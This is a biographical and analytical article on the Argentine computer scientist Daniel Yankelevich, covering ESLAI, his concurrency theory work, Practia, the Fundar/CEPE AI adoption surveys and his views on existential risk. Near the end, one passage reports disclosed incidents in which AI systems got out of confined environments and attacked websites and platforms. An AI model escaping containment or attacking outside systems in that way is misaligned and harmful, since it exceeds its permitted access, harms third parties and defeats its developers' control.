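# Daniel Yankelevich: computer scientist, software entrepreneur and AI policy researcher in Argentina

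## Training, academic research and the software company Practia

Daniel Yankelevich is an Argentine computer scientist who co-founded and ran the software consultancy Practia. He is now a principal researcher at Fundar, a Buenos Aires think tank that researches and designs public policy. He first worked on the theory of concurrent systems, whose parts run at the same time, and moved into AI policy after a long career in business.

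He started programming at 15, on an Atari 2600 games console with a Basic cartridge and on a ZX80, an early home computer that he had brought from England, according to Canal-AR's *Daniel Yankelevich*, a summary of an interview from June 2026. Fundar's *Daniel Yankelevich*, a staff profile, is the fullest source on his formal training. It lists a first degree from the Latin American School of Information Technology (ESLAI, from its Spanish name), a doctorate from the University of Pisa and postdoctoral work at North Carolina State University. The profile gives no dates for these, and other sources give only some.

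### ESLAI

ESLAI, a very small but ambitious school, opened in 1986 in a country house in Pereyra Iraola Park, between Buenos Aires and La Plata. Raúl Alfonsín, the first elected president after the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, wanted a national electronics and software industry, and the universities could not yet supply the people it needed. Arias (2009), in *Política Informática y Educación*, reconstructs the school's history from surviving minutes and interviews with its founders and teachers. She reports that a mission of international specialists had found Argentine training in computing deplorable because it produced technicians who knew little theory and could not do creative work.

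Manuel Sadosky, the mathematician whom Alfonsín had put in charge of science and technology, modelled the computing school ESLAI on Argentina's Balseiro Institute, a physics school that takes students partway through a degree elsewhere and has them study full time on a scholarship. From 177 applicants, ESLAI admitted a first class of 33, eight of them from other Latin American countries, and gave the students housing and a living allowance.

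Jorge Aguirre, twice the school's deputy director, describes its course in a 2003 issue of the *Newsletter* of SADIO, the Argentine society for informatics and operations research. Yankelevich guest-edited the issue, which was about the school. Students entered after two years of university and spent two years on compulsory subjects and programming workshops, then a third on electives, an internship and a thesis. The National University of Luján awarded the degree, a *licenciatura*, which has no exact English equivalent. Fundar calls Yankelevich's a BA, and he has called it a master's.

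Business people told the school at the time that its training was too theoretical for a country that needed programmers, its director Jorge Vidart recalled in the same newsletter, and some of them later praised how fast the graduates adapted. Álvaro Pereira Paz, a graduate of the second class who was working at Oracle, partly agreed with the complaint. He would have replaced some of the formal methods with software engineering, and he thought too many internships took place in universities. But he also remembered having a computer for every two students and writing thousands of lines of code.

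Most of the visiting teachers came from Europe. Norma Lijtmaer, who managed the Italian side of the project, reports in the newsletter that Italy paid for seven visiting full professors. One was her husband, Ugo Montanari of Pisa. Italy also offered graduates seven renewable yearly grants, mainly for doctorates at Italian universities. Yankelevich went on to do a doctorate through this connection, though neither Lijtmaer nor Fundar records whether he held one of the grants.

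The school worked normally for four years. By December 1989, 54 of the 59 students in its first two intakes had graduated. Its main funder, an intergovernmental informatics body in Rome known as the IBI, had by then dissolved, and Argentina had agreed to pay the school what the country owed the IBI. Each payment needed paperwork from the undersecretary for informatics, who from July 1989 served a new president, Carlos Menem, of the rival Peronist party. The payments came late, during hyperinflation. According to minutes cited by Arias, the delayed money was worth 17 per cent of the total. In 1990 salaries and scholarships stopped, the caterer stopped delivering food, and the students set up a communal kitchen. A payment in July allowed the second term to begin, but by September the money had run out again and the classrooms closed for good. Nobody formally shut the school. Until at least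 July 1991, its academic committee continued to approve courses that its students took elsewhere.

People who were there disagree about the cause. In his editorial, Yankelevich blames the short-sightedness, arrogance and stupidity of "some mediocre officials". Gabriel Baum, who taught at the school, saw a desire to destroy anything associated with Alfonsín. Aguirre was less certain, and suspected ineptitude and personal grudges more than a clear political decision. Enrique Draier, an adviser in the new science secretariat, says he tried to save the school. He told Arias that its organisers had been arrogant to think it could outlive a change of government. Others faulted the foundation that ran it for not seeking other funding in time.

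Arias spoke mostly to founders and staff, which tilts the testimony towards the political explanation, but the minutes support much of it. In mid-1990 the two sides were negotiating three months of funding in return for new members on the foundation's board. The secretariat then said it did not have the money. The school wanted independence, and the secretariat did not want to fund a project it had not started and could not control. Hyperinflation had made the school fragile, but it closed because of a decision about funding, or a refusal to make one.

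Yankelevich used his editorial to answer old criticisms of the school: that its graduates would all emigrate, that Argentina had no use for people so qualified, and that each cost as much as ten ordinary graduates. He pointed to former students working in universities, companies and government. He admitted that many had left and never returned, but doubted that the share was higher than at other universities, though he gave no count. According to Aguirre's figures, 25 graduates and five junior teachers went abroad for postgraduate study with foreign funding. Yankelevich wrote that official policy toward those who wanted to come back had been closer to expulsion than to retention. He also thought the school had made a basic mistake, as shown by how quietly it could be closed.

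### Pisa and North Carolina

Yankelevich (2008) recalls his first morning in Pisa in *Abstraction for a Career in Industry*, an essay for Montanari's 65th birthday. He had landed on Friday night after a 15-hour journey. Montanari, who believed in getting over jet lag quickly, telephoned at 7:30 on Saturday, and by 8:30 the two were discussing category theory, models of concurrent computation and process algebras.

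The essay dates his arrival, or perhaps only the degree that came before it, to December 1989. That seems a little late for his arrival, because the bibliography page *Daniel Yankelevich*, on the CSAuthors database, begins with a paper on process calculi in a 1989 conference volume, so he was already publishing in the field by then. He may have started the work at ESLAI, where Montanari had taught, or his memory may be a year out. ESLAI's first class graduated in December 1988.

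Canal-AR describes his technical field, including his doctorate, as distributed databases, which is probably a mistake. None of the titles in his bibliography before 1999 concerns databases. Nearly all concern distributed or concurrent systems, which he also remembers discussing on his first day in Pisa.

Fundar mentions that Yankelevich spent time at North Carolina State University but gives no date or subject. The stay was most likely in the first half of the 1990s, since he was a founding partner of a company that began in Buenos Aires in 1995. Fundar also says he took part in projects with the US National Science Foundation and Italy's National Research Council.

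### Concurrent systems

Of the 27 publications in the bibliography, 19 are on software architecture or the theory of concurrent systems, and these appeared between 1989 and 2000. The earlier ones are about how to tell when two descriptions of a system whose parts run at the same time describe the same system.

Theorists make the question exact by writing systems in a process calculus, a small formal language for things that act and interact. Yankelevich's titles refer to CCS, the Calculus of Communicating Systems, which the British computer scientist Robin Milner published in 1980. In CCS, `0` is the process that does nothing. The process `a.P` performs the action `a` and then behaves like `P`. `P + Q` behaves like either `P` or `Q`, and the first action determines which. `P | Q` runs both side by side and lets them synchronise when one offers an action and the other offers its complement.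 An outside observer sees this synchronisation only as a silent step.

Bisimulation is the standard test of whether two processes are equivalent. Two processes are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes, and can keep matching after that step. Formally, they must be linked by a relation `R` such that whenever `R` links `P` to `Q` and `P` can do `a` and become `P'`, `Q` can also do `a` and become some `Q'` to which `R` links `P'`. The same must hold with the roles reversed. This is stricter than requiring both processes to allow the same sequences of actions. For example, `a.(b.0 + c.0)` and `a.b.0 + a.c.0` both allow `a` then `b`, or `a` then `c`, but they are not bisimilar because after `a` the first can still do either `b` or `c`, while the second can do only one of them.

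Bisimulation has a blind spot, and Yankelevich worked on it for several years. Let `a` stand for printing a receipt and `b` for updating the stock list, and compare two shops:

- Shop 1 is `a.0 | b.0`. It has two machines, one that prints and one that updates.
- Shop 2 is `a.b.0 + b.a.0`. It has a single machine that does both jobs, in either order.

Each shop can start with `a` or `b`, can then do only the other action, and then stops. Every step in one shop matches a step in the other, so the two are bisimilar. But if the machine that printed the receipt breaks down straight afterwards, only shop 1 can still update its stock.

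Location equivalence fixes this by letting the observer see where each action happens. Gérard Boudol, Ilaria Castellani, Matthew Hennessy and Astrid Kiehn developed the idea in the early 1990s. Whenever a component performs a visible action, it receives a new place name, and the addresses of its later actions begin with that name. In shop 1, the receipt comes out at address `l` and the stock update happens at an unrelated address, `m`. In shop 2, the receipt also comes out at `l`, but the update has the address `l.m` because the same machine does both. Two systems are location equivalent only if they can match each other's steps, including the addresses. The two shops are not location equivalent because the addresses of their stock updates don't match.

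Where something happens is also different from what caused it. Suppose shop 1's printer signals the other machine when it has finished, and the other machine waits for that signal. The receipt then always comes before the update and causes it, just as in a one-machine shop that always prints first. An observer could tell these two shops apart by tracking where events happen, but not by tracking only their causes. Yankelevich published on both location and causality, for example in *A Parametric Approach to Localities* (1992) and *Read-Write Causality* (1994).

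The word "parametric" recurs in his titles. A parametric theory describes the steps of a system once and leaves open whether the observer records the actions alone, their causes or their places. Each choice produces a different definition of equivalence between systems, and the same proofs or software can serve several of them. Recording places also creates a computational problem. A program that runs in a loop adds a new place name at every round, so its addresses grow without limit, but the usual algorithms for reducing a system to its smallest equivalent form need a finite list of states. *Efficient Minimization up to Location Equivalence* (1996) addresses this problem.

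From about 1996 his research moved closer to everyday software development. Architects assemble large programs from components written by different people, and two components that are each correct can still fail to work together. For example, if one waits for a confirmation before sending its data and the other waits for the data before confirming, both wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock. The obvious check is to examine every combined state of the system, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations. *Static Checking of System Behaviors Using Derived Component Assumptions* (2000) belongs to a line of work that avoids most of this checking. The analyst derives from each component the assumptions it makes about its neighbours, then compares them with the neighbours' actual behaviour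 before anyone runs the program.

### Data quality

The four papers of the second phase, from 1999 to 2007, deal with how to measure the quality of the data in a company's files. Proofs don't help with this problem, because nobody can deduce from a database whether a customer has moved house.

An analyst can split data quality into properties and measure each one. If 800 of the 10,000 records in a customer file have no tax number, that field is 92 per cent complete. If 300 of the remaining 9,200 numbers break the official format, about 97 per cent of those present are valid. A third property, accuracy, is whether a valid number belongs to the right person, and to measure it somebody has to check a sample of records against the real world. *A Homogeneous Framework to Measure Data Quality* (1999) addresses how to bring such measures under one scheme.

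*Quality Mining* (2001) uses data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large files, for the same purpose. The general idea is to find patterns and then check the records that break them. If 99 per cent of the records with a certain postcode name the same town, the other one per cent may be wrong. This saves work because nobody has to write the rules by hand, but if enough clerks make the same error, the error becomes the pattern and the correct records look wrong. A 2002 paper reports on industrial experience with an assessment method, and a 2007 paper in the *International Journal of Information Quality* returns to such assessments.

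By then Yankelevich had been in business for over a decade. He wrote in 2008 that his discussions with Montanari sometimes ended in papers, but that most of the knowledge was lost, as happens in academia "too often for my taste". He stayed involved in research, publishing a case study in 2016 on the analysis of transport data and its use in business. The following year he gave the keynote at a workshop on software engineering research and industrial practice, with a title beginning *You Don't Need to Be Rich to Do Research*.

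### Practia

Practia began in Buenos Aires in 1995 as a software engineering firm, its founders' shared speciality, according to Publicis Sapient (2023), the consultancy that later bought it. Yankelevich was therefore publishing on process calculi and architecture for the company's first five years, and he turned to data quality while he was in business. Fundar names him as a founding partner and chief executive of the group but does not give his years as chief executive.

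Practia sold process management, software engineering, project management and system testing, and expanded from Argentina across Latin America, according to its regional chief operating officer in Investment Reports' *Carlos Farfan* (2025). Farfan says that income from several countries also made the group less dependent on Argentina's unstable economy. The interview is promotional, but his reasoning is plausible for a company that lived through the crisis of 2001. In 2017 Practia opened a laboratory where clients could try technologies such as augmented reality and computer vision. Its clients have included Banco de Chile, Telefónica, Western Union and Santander, according to The Drum's *Publicis continues Latin American expansion with Practia digital transformation deal*. BNamericas' *After Practia acquisition, Publicis Sapient plots its LatAm strategy* also lists the industrial group Techint.

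The buyer's law firm, Marval O'Farrell Mairal (2023), lists Pragma Consultores as one of three Argentine companies included in the sale, along with Pragma Tecnología y Desarrollo and Pragmática Technologies. So by 2023 Practia was the name of the group and Pragma Consultores was a legal entity within it. Neither the law firm nor Publicis explains whether the founders traded as Pragma in 1995 and took the name Practia later.

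Yankelevich was still on the board of one of these companies, Pragmática Technologies, shortly before the sale. An August 2019 notice in the Boletín Oficial, the official gazette, titled *PRAGMATICA TECHNOLOGIES S.A*, records his reappointment as a director under a different president, alongside Farfan and Nelson Sprejer, another of Practia's founders.

On 30 March 2023 the French advertising and communications group Publicis announced that it was buying Practia and would make it part of Publicis Sapient, its technology consultancy. Practia then had about 1,200 staff, offices in Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Peru, Brazil, Colombia and Spain, and a commercial presence in Uruguay and the United States. It had served more than 1,000 clients over its history. Publicis did not disclose the price. Sprejer spoke for the founders. The announcement does not mention Yankelevich, and there is no public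 record of what part, if any, he had in the sale.

Publicis Sapient had no operation in Latin America before the purchase. Its chief executive, Nigel Vaz, told El Cronista that it bought Practia because the region's companies were digitising fast and because it needed Latin American engineers to serve its clients in the United States. Practia became the firm's third large delivery centre, after India and Eastern Europe. Vaz also said that Practia's managers would move to the new owner, and Farfan, at least, was still in the job two years later.

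Yankelevich had graduated from ESLAI. One of the officials who created the school told Arias they had hoped that European software firms would subcontract work to Argentine programmers. In a 2003 editorial, Yankelevich complained that Argentines gaped at India's software exports and forgot that people at home had once had the same vision. Twenty years later, a French group included the company he helped to found alongside India in its list of delivery centres, but he had hoped for an industry that grew together with Argentina's own universities and research.

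According to Fundar, he has taught and done research at several of those universities, held visiting professorships elsewhere in the region, and supervised undergraduate and doctoral theses. He advised the Sadosky Foundation, named after ESLAI's founder, on technology transfer, which means putting research results to use. He also advised Argentina's science ministry, the University of San Andrés and the graduate programme of the Buenos Aires Institute of Technology. He now directs a programme on data and business at Torcuato Di Tella University.

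## Policy research at Fundar and the national AI surveys

According to Canal-AR, Yankelevich works on AI and society at Fundar, whose president is the entrepreneur Sebastián Ceria. Yankelevich's entry on Fundar's website dates from 19 August 2020, so he had probably joined by then, two and a half years before the sale of Practia. The site lists him under two research agendas, AI for development and data for development.

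The same entry is the source for his directorship at Torcuato Di Tella University. Fundar last revised it in January 2025, and he may have left the post since. A report on an October 2026 event at Di Tella introduces Yankelevich only as a Fundar researcher, though it gives the university title of the man who shared the stage with him. This is weak evidence about whether he still holds the post.

His best-documented work at Fundar is a pair of national surveys from 2025 on how people in Argentina and Uruguay use AI and what they think of it. Fundar ran them with CEPE, the public policy centre of Di Tella's School of Government. Yankelevich is one of thirteen authors. Both survey reports list him first in Fundar's team, out of alphabetical order, and list the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, CEPE's founder, first in CEPE's. The two men therefore probably led the work, though neither report specifies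 individual contributions.

### The 2025 surveys in Argentina and Uruguay

The larger survey, reported in *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Argentina* (Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,589 adults, who answered 34 closed questions in August and September 2025. The questions covered only generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. The research company Netquest supplied the respondents from a panel of people who had already signed up to answer online questionnaires. Quotas for gender, age, education, socioeconomic level and region made the sample resemble the 2022 census. The team excluded anyone who failed an attention check, then weighted the answers to make up for a shortage of poorer and less educated people. The weights ranged from 0.59 to 2.55 per respondent.

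In August the same team surveyed 500 adults in Uruguay, again through Netquest, and Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues (2025), in *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Uruguay*, give the results. The shares of people who used generative AI for personal purposes were similar in the two countries:

| Group | Argentina | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Born 1997 or later | 63.9% | 54.5% |
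| Born 1981 to 1996 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Born 1965 to 1980 | 38.4% | 35.2% |
| Born 1946 to 1964 | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| High income | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| Middle income | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Low income | 29.7% | 23.1% |
| Women | 48.2% | 39.3% |
| Men | 43.1% | 44.5% |

The Uruguayan document contains several paragraphs left over from the Argentine version, so anyone using its figures should take care. One page puts AI use at 48.2 per cent among Uruguayan women and 43.1 per cent among men, which is impossible because the rate for the whole sample is 41.8 per cent. The methodological annex is also the Argentine one, including its sample of 1,589 cases.

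Education made as much difference as age or income. In Argentina, 61.7 per cent of university graduates used generative AI, compared with 29.5 per cent of people who had not finished secondary school.

Most Argentine users (61.2 per cent) used AI a few times a week or a month, while 28.5 per cent used it almost daily. Only 2.1 per cent paid for it. The most common purpose, for 69 per cent, was finding information or getting help with paperwork and everyday tasks. One user in five used it for open-ended conversation or emotional support. That share was 25.4 per cent among users who had not finished secondary school and 11.1 per cent among those with a higher education.

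These levels quickly became outdated. Costa (2026), in *Según Oxford, la Argentina lidera el boom del uso de la inteligencia*, cites a Reuters Institute finding that weekly use in Argentina rose from 21 to 68 per cent in two years. The two studies measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but 45.5 per cent is almost certainly too low for late 2026.

### What an online panel cannot show

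A quota sample resembles the population in the traits that have quotas, but may differ from it in others. Netquest could find the right number of women over 60 with a secondary education, but they had all volunteered to fill in questionnaires on a screen and were probably more at ease with new software than others in the same group. People without internet access could not take part. If one adult in ten were offline and none of them used AI, the Argentine figure would drop from 45.5 to 41 per cent. Weighting by education does not correct this, since it only gives more weight to the less educated people who are online.

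The study's main conclusion is that the obstacle to wider use of AI is understanding, not access. Asked what held them back, 49.3 per cent of Argentine respondents chose lack of knowledge or doubts about the usefulness of AI, 27 per cent chose ethics and privacy, and 17.5 per cent chose cost or difficulty of access. But everybody who answered was already online, so the survey could hardly have found that access was the main problem. The most common answer also combines two obstacles. A course helps someone who doesn't know how to use a chatbot, but may do nothing for someone who knows how and sees no point in it.

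Then there is chance. Women in the Argentine sample were 5.1 percentage points ahead of men in personal use, and a different 1,589 people would have given a somewhat different gap. For a random sample, the standard error of the difference between two shares `p1` and `p2`, in groups of `n1` and `n2` people, is

`SE = √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )`

The sample had slightly too many men, but the split was close enough to even to assume about 795 people in each group. With shares of 48.2 and 43.1 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points. A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, to pass the usual 95 per cent test, so the gap of 5.1 points just passes.

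It probably fails once the answers are weighted. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to `(Σw)²/Σw²`, where `w` is each person's weight. A reduction of more than about 8 per cent would raise the threshold above 5.1 points, and weights ranging from 0.59 to 2.55 could easily cause a larger reduction. A reduction of one sixth, for example, would raise the threshold to 5.4 points.

Avenburg and colleagues conclude that Argentina has no gender gap in AI use. That goes a little too far, since the same arithmetic allows a ten-point lead for women. But the data do make it unlikely that men have a sizeable lead, as they do in some other countries. In Uruguay men led by 5.2 points, almost the same margin as women's lead in the Argentine sample, but with only 500 respondents the difference would have to reach about 8.6 points to be statistically significant.

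The other gaps are too large to be due to chance. The youngest Argentine group was 35 points ahead of the oldest. Even if each group had only 200 members, chance would account for about nine points.

All these calculations treat the panel as a random sample, which it was not, so they give only the minimum error to allow for. No formula covers the error from asking only people who join panels.

### Trust, risk and regulation

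About 11 per cent of Argentine respondents had high trust in generative AI and its results, 48.1 per cent had moderate trust, and 26.1 per cent had little or none. Asked how they felt about its progress, 40.5 per cent chose *expectante*, which means roughly "waiting to see". Optimists outnumbered pessimists by almost three to one.

When asked about risks, 39.6 per cent of respondents picked ethics, privacy and security, 31.8 per cent the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and 20.6 per cent the loss of jobs. Misinformation, bias and invented answers together drew 14.6 per cent. The top category is hard to interpret because it is so broad. Someone who fears identity theft and someone who thinks chatbots exploit artists would both choose it. None of these categories concerns AI causing a catastrophe, so the results don't show how many Argentines worry about that.

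Men and women differed more in their worries about AI than in their use of it. Women picked ethics, privacy and security more often than men did (44.9 per cent against 36), and men picked job losses more often (23.5 against 16). Both differences are well beyond the threshold for statistical significance.

Avenburg and colleagues infer that Argentines are less afraid for their jobs than workers abroad, because Boston Consulting Group found that 41 per cent of the people it surveyed feared losing theirs. The comparison doesn't work because the Argentine respondents chose the main risks of AI from a list, rather than saying whether they were afraid, and a worker who is very afraid may still put privacy first. In the same Argentine survey, 43 per cent expected AI to change their own work a great deal within five years.

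In the Argentine survey, 61 per cent of respondents wanted rules for the use of AI in the country and 18.7 per cent did not. Support was 57 per cent in the youngest generation and 71.5 per cent in the oldest. Overall opinion in Uruguay was similar, with 58.4 per cent in favour and 15.2 per cent against, but only 37.3 per cent of the youngest group there wanted regulation.

Argentines also answered a separate question about what the state should do about AI, and could give more than one answer. Of the respondents, 45.6 per cent chose regulating to protect rights, 24.6 per cent ensuring equal access, 20.8 per cent staying out of it, 19.3 per cent paying for national research and development, and 15.1 per cent promoting AI in public services. At least 15 per cent therefore wanted regulation but did not choose it as a task for the state. Some may have had other priorities or been thinking of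 rules that companies set for themselves. The survey measured support for regulation in general, without naming a rule or a cost, and such support often shrinks when a specific bill comes up.

### AI at work and shadow AI

Among Argentine respondents with jobs, 27.5 per cent were using generative AI for work or trying it out. The rate was 31.2 per cent for registered employees and between 20 and 25 per cent for other workers. Of those who used it at work, 82.2 per cent used free versions and 6.2 per cent had an employer who paid. Sixteen per cent had a workplace with an official AI strategy, and 13.7 per cent had received training from their employer. At most about 440 people can have answered these questions, so the margin of error for the 16 per cent figure is at least 3.5 percentage points either way.

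Yankelevich's explanation is that adoption comes from below, as people start using AI on their own. This produces what he calls shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools at work outside any plan of the employer. It can be harmless, but if an accountant pastes a client's books into a free chatbot, the firm doesn't know where the data went, and nobody checks the answer. The survey figures fit his explanation but don't show how much of this use is hidden. The staff of a shop with three employees and a boss who encourages everyone to try ChatGPT would also report a free version and no strategy.

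Among people who used AI at work, 62.2 per cent said they did the same tasks in less time and 26.9 per cent said they did more tasks. The paper treats this as a positive effect on productivity, but the evidence is weaker than that. The figures exclude people who tried AI at work and gave it up, and an employee who finishes early and tells nobody saves time without increasing the firm's output.

Levy Yeyati was less enthusiastic in El Cronista than in the report he co-wrote. He told the newspaper that work use is individual experimentation that companies have not built into their processes, and that efficient, productive adoption is still far off. He compared the typical use to a sophisticated Google. In support, the newspaper wrongly reports the survey as finding that 71 per cent of work users use AI "only" to look for information. Respondents could name several uses, and the nine in the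 report add up to 214 per cent, or about two per person. More than a quarter of work users also analysed data with AI, and 11.5 per cent automated programming tasks. The figures for strategy and training do support his point about companies.

El Cronista makes another mistake of the same kind when it presents the 49.3 per cent who lacked knowledge or saw no use as a share of people who do not use AI, rather than of everyone surveyed.

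Avenburg and colleagues' own percentages show that about one in six Uruguayan adults uses AI at work, fewer than the one in five (20.6 per cent) they report. Every published figure for Uruguayan work users fits a group of exactly 81 people, of whom 63 used ChatGPT, 13 had an employer with a strategy, and three had a paid version. Those 81 people are 16.2 per cent of the 500 respondents. The 20.6 per cent must be a share of some 393 people, presumably those with jobs, which makes it comparable with Argentina's 27.5 per cent. The proportion of work users with an employer strategy was again 16 per cent, but with only 81 people the true value could be anywhere from 8 to 24 per cent.

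### The 2026 survey of small and medium firms

In 2026 Fundar and CEPE moved from surveying individuals to surveying companies, having run a pilot in Argentina the year before. The new survey used data from the Observatorio PyME, a foundation that studies small and medium-sized firms, and had support from the Inter-American Development Bank. According to 4SEMANAS's *IA en Argentina* (2026), 41.6 per cent of small and medium-sized firms reported using at least one AI technology, and nearly half of the rest planned to start within 24 months. In the software sector the share was 85.4 per cent, and firms there used more advanced methods such as machine learning. Much of manufacturing used only generative tools, for support work such as marketing, administration and sales. Of the firms that used AI, 56 per cent were still experimenting with it. Firms that lagged in AI also tended to have lagged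 in earlier digital technology.

Press accounts mix these results with others. The 4SEMANAS article opens with a finding from a global IBM study of chief executives that nine companies in ten are exploring or installing AI and only one in ten gets real value from it. Canal-AR's summary of its June interview with Yankelevich says the company survey conducted with the Observatorio PyME found large gaps by age and socioeconomic level and none by gender, but those findings match the 2025 survey of individuals.

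Other estimates of AI adoption among Argentine firms vary widely. Revista Mercado's *Encuesta del IAE* puts it at 93 per cent, based on the IAE business school's online survey of 221 owners of small and medium firms in July and August 2026. Perfil's *La IA en Argentina podría aportar US$ 5.000 millones adicionales al PBI* (2026) gives 11.2 per cent for all Argentine companies. Chance accounts for only three or four points of the gap, even with 221 respondents. Different definitions explain much of it. The 11.2 per cent are companies that have formally made AI part of how they work, and Dergarabedian's *La baja inversión y la escasa adopción frenan la IA en Argentina* (2026) also reports, from a University of San Andrés study, that few firms have done so. An owner who has asked ChatGPT to write an advertisement can truthfully answer yes to a looser question. Owners who take part in a business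 school's online survey may also be unusually interested in new management trends.

Shadow AI is another reason the two surveys' figures differ. A firm where one employee in ten uses a chatbot counts as using AI only if the owner knows about it. If each worker had a 27.5 per cent chance of using AI, as in the 2025 survey, independently of colleagues, a firm with five workers would have at least one user with probability `1 − 0.725⁵`, or 80 per cent. The real figure must be lower, because users cluster in the same offices and the panel probably overstates use. Still, 80 per cent is so far above the 41.6 per cent reported in 2026 that many firms that reported no AI probably had employees using it. Finding out how many would require asking employees and employers in the same companies, which neither survey did.

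### The diaspora network and nadIA

In June 2026 Yankelevich said he was spending most of his time on the survey with the Observatorio PyME and on the Red de la Diáspora Latinoamericana en IA, a network of Latin American AI specialists who live abroad and want to contribute to the region's development. The network aims to bring together enough specialists to influence debates about AI as a group. Canal-AR names no members and reports no results so far.

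The idea recalls his 2003 complaint about how Argentina treated ESLAI graduates who wanted to come home. Joining the network is easier than returning, because a researcher in California can advise a ministry in Buenos Aires without giving up a laboratory or a salary. It is unclear whether many will do so year after year.

The surveys now belong to a larger initiative, nadIA (Argentine Artificial Intelligence Node). Fundar and CEPE presented it on 2 October 2026 at Di Tella to more than 100 people from companies, government, international bodies and universities, according to Canal-AR's *nadIA Summit*. nadIA had already published its first report, the survey of small and medium firms, by the end of July. Fundar and CEPE published the 2025 surveys under only their own names, and nadIA later adopted them.

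Mariana Barrera, CEPE's executive director and a co-author of the survey, said the purpose was to get people from universities, government, international bodies and business to talk to one another. In 2025 the two institutions had set out more practical aims, which were to promote responsible and productive use of AI in companies, give governments evidence for policy, and teach the public and the workforce how to use AI. Yankelevich and Levy Yeyati closed the October event with a debate on adoption, regulation and the region's place in AI.

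## His positions on AI risk, regulation and digital sovereignty

Yankelevich opened his debate with Levy Yeyati at the nadIA Summit in October by questioning the discussion of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. He gave his view of digital sovereignty, a country's capacity to decide for itself how it builds and uses digital technology, in his June interview.

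### Existential risk

Yankelevich argued that productivity and the impact on education would not matter at all if there were a 60 per cent chance of AI killing everyone. The figure was hypothetical, not his estimate of the risk. Canal-AR reports that he considered the debate "paralysing" and distant.

His point is strongest as advice on what to discuss at a meeting in Buenos Aires. A school system can train its teachers and a factory owner can reorganise a production line, but neither has any say in what a laboratory in California builds next. If the meeting starts from the premise that everyone will probably die, people may go home with nothing to do, even about the problems they could have solved. Levy Yeyati also wanted to change the subject. He said that Argentina was a little behind in both the debate and its plans, and had to start moving.

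But the argument doesn't show that the probability is low, because an unwelcome consequence of a high probability is not evidence against it. Yankelevich therefore needs another premise, and "distant" could mean either that the catastrophe is far off in time or that Argentina can do nothing about it.

The claim that nothing else would matter is also too strong. Let `p` be the probability of extinction and `V` the value of the future if people survive. Suppose a productivity policy would improve that future by a fraction `g`, while the same effort spent on safety would lower `p` by an amount `d`. The productivity policy adds `(1 − p)gV` to the expected value of the future, and the safety work adds `dV`. Safety is the better use of the effort when

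`d > (1 − p)g`

If a productivity policy would make the future 1 per cent better and the risk is 10 per cent, safety work has to reduce the risk by more than 0.9 percentage points to be worth more. If the risk is 60 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.4 points. The higher risk makes safety work more attractive, but the productivity policy keeps 40 per cent of its value. If Argentina cannot change the risk at all, `d` is zero and the productivity policy is worth more at any risk below 100 per cent. So Yankelevich could accept a high estimate of the risk and still want to talk about productivity, provided he is right that Argentina has no influence.

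It is harder to argue that the danger is far off. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* of September 2026. This is a personal judgement, and Hubinger considers current models low-risk. But a decade is not long in education policy, which Yankelevich wanted to discuss instead. A child who started primary school in Argentina in 2026 will finish secondary school in about 2037, so planning for that child's working life already means planning beyond Hubinger's ten years.

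Argentina's lack of influence is a better premise, though it may not last. The country has little effect on the risk today because it has a small part in the industry. President Javier Milei's government wants to make it one of the world's four AI hubs, partly by offering more flexible rules than the United States, China or the European Union, according to Universidad Austral's *Anuncio del plan estratégico para la Argentina en IA y energía nuclear*. If Argentina hosted large data centres, it could set conditions on what companies trained in them. It could also increase the risk by attracting companies that wanted to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

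Santiago Bilinkis, an Argentine technologist and populariser of science, thinks the danger deserves attention now. In a podcast interview reported in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros* (Hadad, 2026), he called it ridiculous to think that people would set the rules for a creature more intelligent than themselves. He also urged limits and regulation. The two statements are consistent only if people impose the limits first, while they still can. If Bilinkis is right, waiting risks losing that chance, which Yankelevich's argument does not take into account.

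Bilinkis is also a small counterexample to the claim about paralysis, because in the same interview he discussed the future of the professions, disinformation, computer attacks and how AI agents are changing work. Other people who take the risk seriously have made practical proposals. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Some audiences may still freeze when they hear that they could all die, but that depends on psychology and on how a speaker presents the subject, and the size of the probability is not enough to determine it.

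Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, rejects the risk for a different reason. He told Menghini (2026), in *No hay evidencia*, that there is no evidence that AI endangers humanity, though he wants people to be aware of what they are doing when they adopt it. Unlike Yankelevich, Ditzend addresses how likely the danger is, so new evidence could prove him wrong.

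We can learn little from the absence of an earlier extinction caused by AI, because nobody would be left to report one. Smaller failures of control are more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents in which AI systems got out of confined environments and attacked websites and platforms, according to La Nación's *Los gigantes de la IA coinciden en querer controlar a sus sistemas* (2026). These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they are some evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, so Ditzend's claim of "no evidence" is too strong.

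### Enabling regulation and self-regulation

Levy Yeyati's case for regulation also starts from extreme risks, but more ordinary ones, such as a medicine that injures the people who take it. He told the summit that whether to regulate was the wrong question to argue about. He wanted enabling regulation, meaning rules that limit extreme risks so that firms can enter a market they would otherwise avoid. His example was a telemedicine start-up, which is very hard to launch without rules because of the potential cost of harming a patient. He said aviation and pharmaceuticals could not operate at all without such a framework.

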